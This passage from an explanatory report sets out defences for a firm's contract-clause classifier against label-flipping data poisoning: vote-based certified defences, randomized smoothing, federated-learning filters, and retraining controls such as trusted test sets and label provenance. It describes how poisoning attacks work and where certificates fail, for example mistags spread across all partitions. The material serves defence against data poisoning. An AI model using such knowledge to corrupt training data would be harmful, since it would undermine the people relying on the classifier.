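A certified defence guarantees that a prediction will stay the same unless more than a stated number of labels change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) provides this guarantee by having several models vote. The firm could split its archive into 50 parts, train a separate model on each, and file a new clause under the type with the most votes. It would have to assign clauses to parts by their text alone, so that changing a tag can't move a clause into another part.

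Each wrong tag then affects one model and can change at most one vote. Suppose 35 models vote "indemnity" and 15 vote "assignment". Nine flipped labels can change nine votes at most, leaving 26 to 24. A tenth could produce a tie. In general, the number of flips that a prediction is certain to withstand is

⌊ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − s) / 2 ⌋

Here s is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee holds whatever labels the attacker chooses, even if the attacker knows the method.

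The drawback is that each model learns from only 2% of the data. With 500 indemnities, each model trains on about ten, which may be too few to learn the type at all. The models could then agree on "assignment" for nearly every indemnity, and the certificate would guarantee a wrong answer. The certificate also doesn't protect against a script that mistags 300 indemnities spread over all 50 parts.

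To partly offset the loss of data, *Deep Partition Aggregation* includes a version in which the models share features learned from all the training inputs, without their labels. With this version, at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images were certified to be classified correctly despite more than 300 flipped labels, about 0.6% of the training set. If the attacker could also add or remove examples, the basic version certified half of the images against nine changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by training several models on each example.

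The voting formula assumes the worst case, in which one flip always changes a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* instead calculates how many flips it takes to change each model's vote. If every vote in the 35 to 15 example took at least three flips to change, a tie would need 30 flips, and the prediction would withstand 29. With this information, ten models on CIFAR-10 withstood up to 26.5% more flips, at the median, than 1,000 models did. The voting formula alone could never certify ten models against more than five flips. The main calculation applies to an idealised network of infinite width, so the firm could not use it directly on a fine-tuned language model.

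Randomized smoothing is an alternative that keeps all the data together. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) bases its guarantee on training with randomly flipped labels. In principle, the prediction is the majority answer over many randomly flipped versions of the training set. Suppose there are two classes and each label flips with a probability of 40%. A label of "indemnity" stays "indemnity" in 60% of versions. If an attacker changes it to "assignment", it becomes "indemnity" in 40%. The attacker's change therefore makes a difference in only 20% of versions and can move the vote by at most 20 percentage points, so an answer with 75% of the vote keeps its majority after any single flip.

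More random flipping strengthens the guarantee but makes the task harder to learn. *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports that the smoothing method had less than 60% accuracy on unpoisoned MNIST, where an ordinary small network reaches about 98%. On CIFAR-10, the smoothing method certified half of the test images against 175 flipped labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* adds that the method works only with linear classifiers, whereas voting can use neural networks.

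### Defences for federated training

When several firms train a shared model without sharing contracts, the server can examine only what they send back. One common defence replaces the average of the participants' weights with the median, so extreme values count for less. Other defences look for participants whose updates differ from the rest.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, search only the output layer for signs of flipped labels. If some participants label dogs as cats, they and the honest participants push the weights for those two classes in opposite directions, but their updates for the other classes are similar. Comparing entire updates can hide this conflict among many irrelevant weights.

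Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, use a simpler signal. Each participant's software reports how accurately the shared model predicts that participant's own labels, and the server gradually excludes participants with persistently low scores. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of participants swapping labels in pairs. With images divided evenly, accuracy averaged over all rounds was 47% with ordinary averaging, 64% with the median and 70% with their method. With images divided unevenly, the figures were 51%, 61% and 68%.

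The method fails if a participant can fake the report. It may also exclude an honest firm whose contracts are so unusual that the shared model performs badly on them.

### Controls across retraining rounds

A firm that retrains every quarter needs to notice damage soon after it begins and to know which labels caused it.

A fixed trusted set addresses the first need, because if the test clauses change each quarter, a lower score may reflect harder clauses instead of worse labels. Li and colleagues showed that adding visual noise to held-out images raised a common estimate of the label error rate by 13 to 19 points on CIFAR-10, although the training labels stayed the same.

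Testing on the same clauses each time also makes small tests more informative. With 50 trusted indemnities, a measured recall of 90% is compatible with a true recall of about 78% to 97%. But suppose six of those clauses go from correct to incorrect after retraining and none go from incorrect to correct. If both directions were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. The firm should still add a separate sample of recent contracts now and then, because a fixed set will miss errors on new kinds of drafting.

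The firm should also report recall for each clause type. The best evidence for this comes from Tolpegin and colleagues' federated learning experiments, in which the model stopped recognising dogs with little effect on its overall accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues describe the attack as hard to detect because it barely affects the classes it does not target.

Records of where each label came from help to trace wrong labels to their source. Suppose ten quarterly batches have each added 200 wrong tags to an archive that now holds 20,000 clauses. If all the wrong tags came from one contractor who supplied 250 tags per batch, the firm can use the records to find and recheck that contractor's 2,500 tags instead of all 20,000. This works even for consistent errors that confident learning would miss.

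Annotators' identities can also improve training directly. Ghiasvand and colleagues gave each annotator a reliability β between 0 and 1, which their program learns along with the model, and treated each tag as a mixture of the model's answer and a random guess among K types:

p(tag) = β · p(type) + (1 − β) / K

Suppose the model gives "assignment" a probability of 0.04, there are 40 types, and an annotator chooses "assignment". The tag has 97% of its normal influence on the model if β is 0.95, but only 29% if β is 0.2. On three datasets labelled by crowds of uneven quality, the method beat the best available alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. The researchers chose the most and least reliable annotators for these tests, so an ordinary team would probably benefit less.

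If the firm has saved an earlier model, it can return to it while it investigates. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Federated models poisoned early in training recovered once honest updates took over, which suggests that returning to a healthy version and training it on clean data should work. Models saved partway through a training run also make auditing easier. On three text tasks with about 40% of labels wrong, Li and colleagues estimated an error rate of 40% to 47% from models saved after one epoch, but usually between 1% and 12% from the fully trained models.

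Restoring an old model leaves the wrong tags in the archive, so the firm should also save the training data and its label records with each model. It should test the old version on the trusted set before using it again, since that version may also have been trained on wrong tags that nobody had noticed yet.
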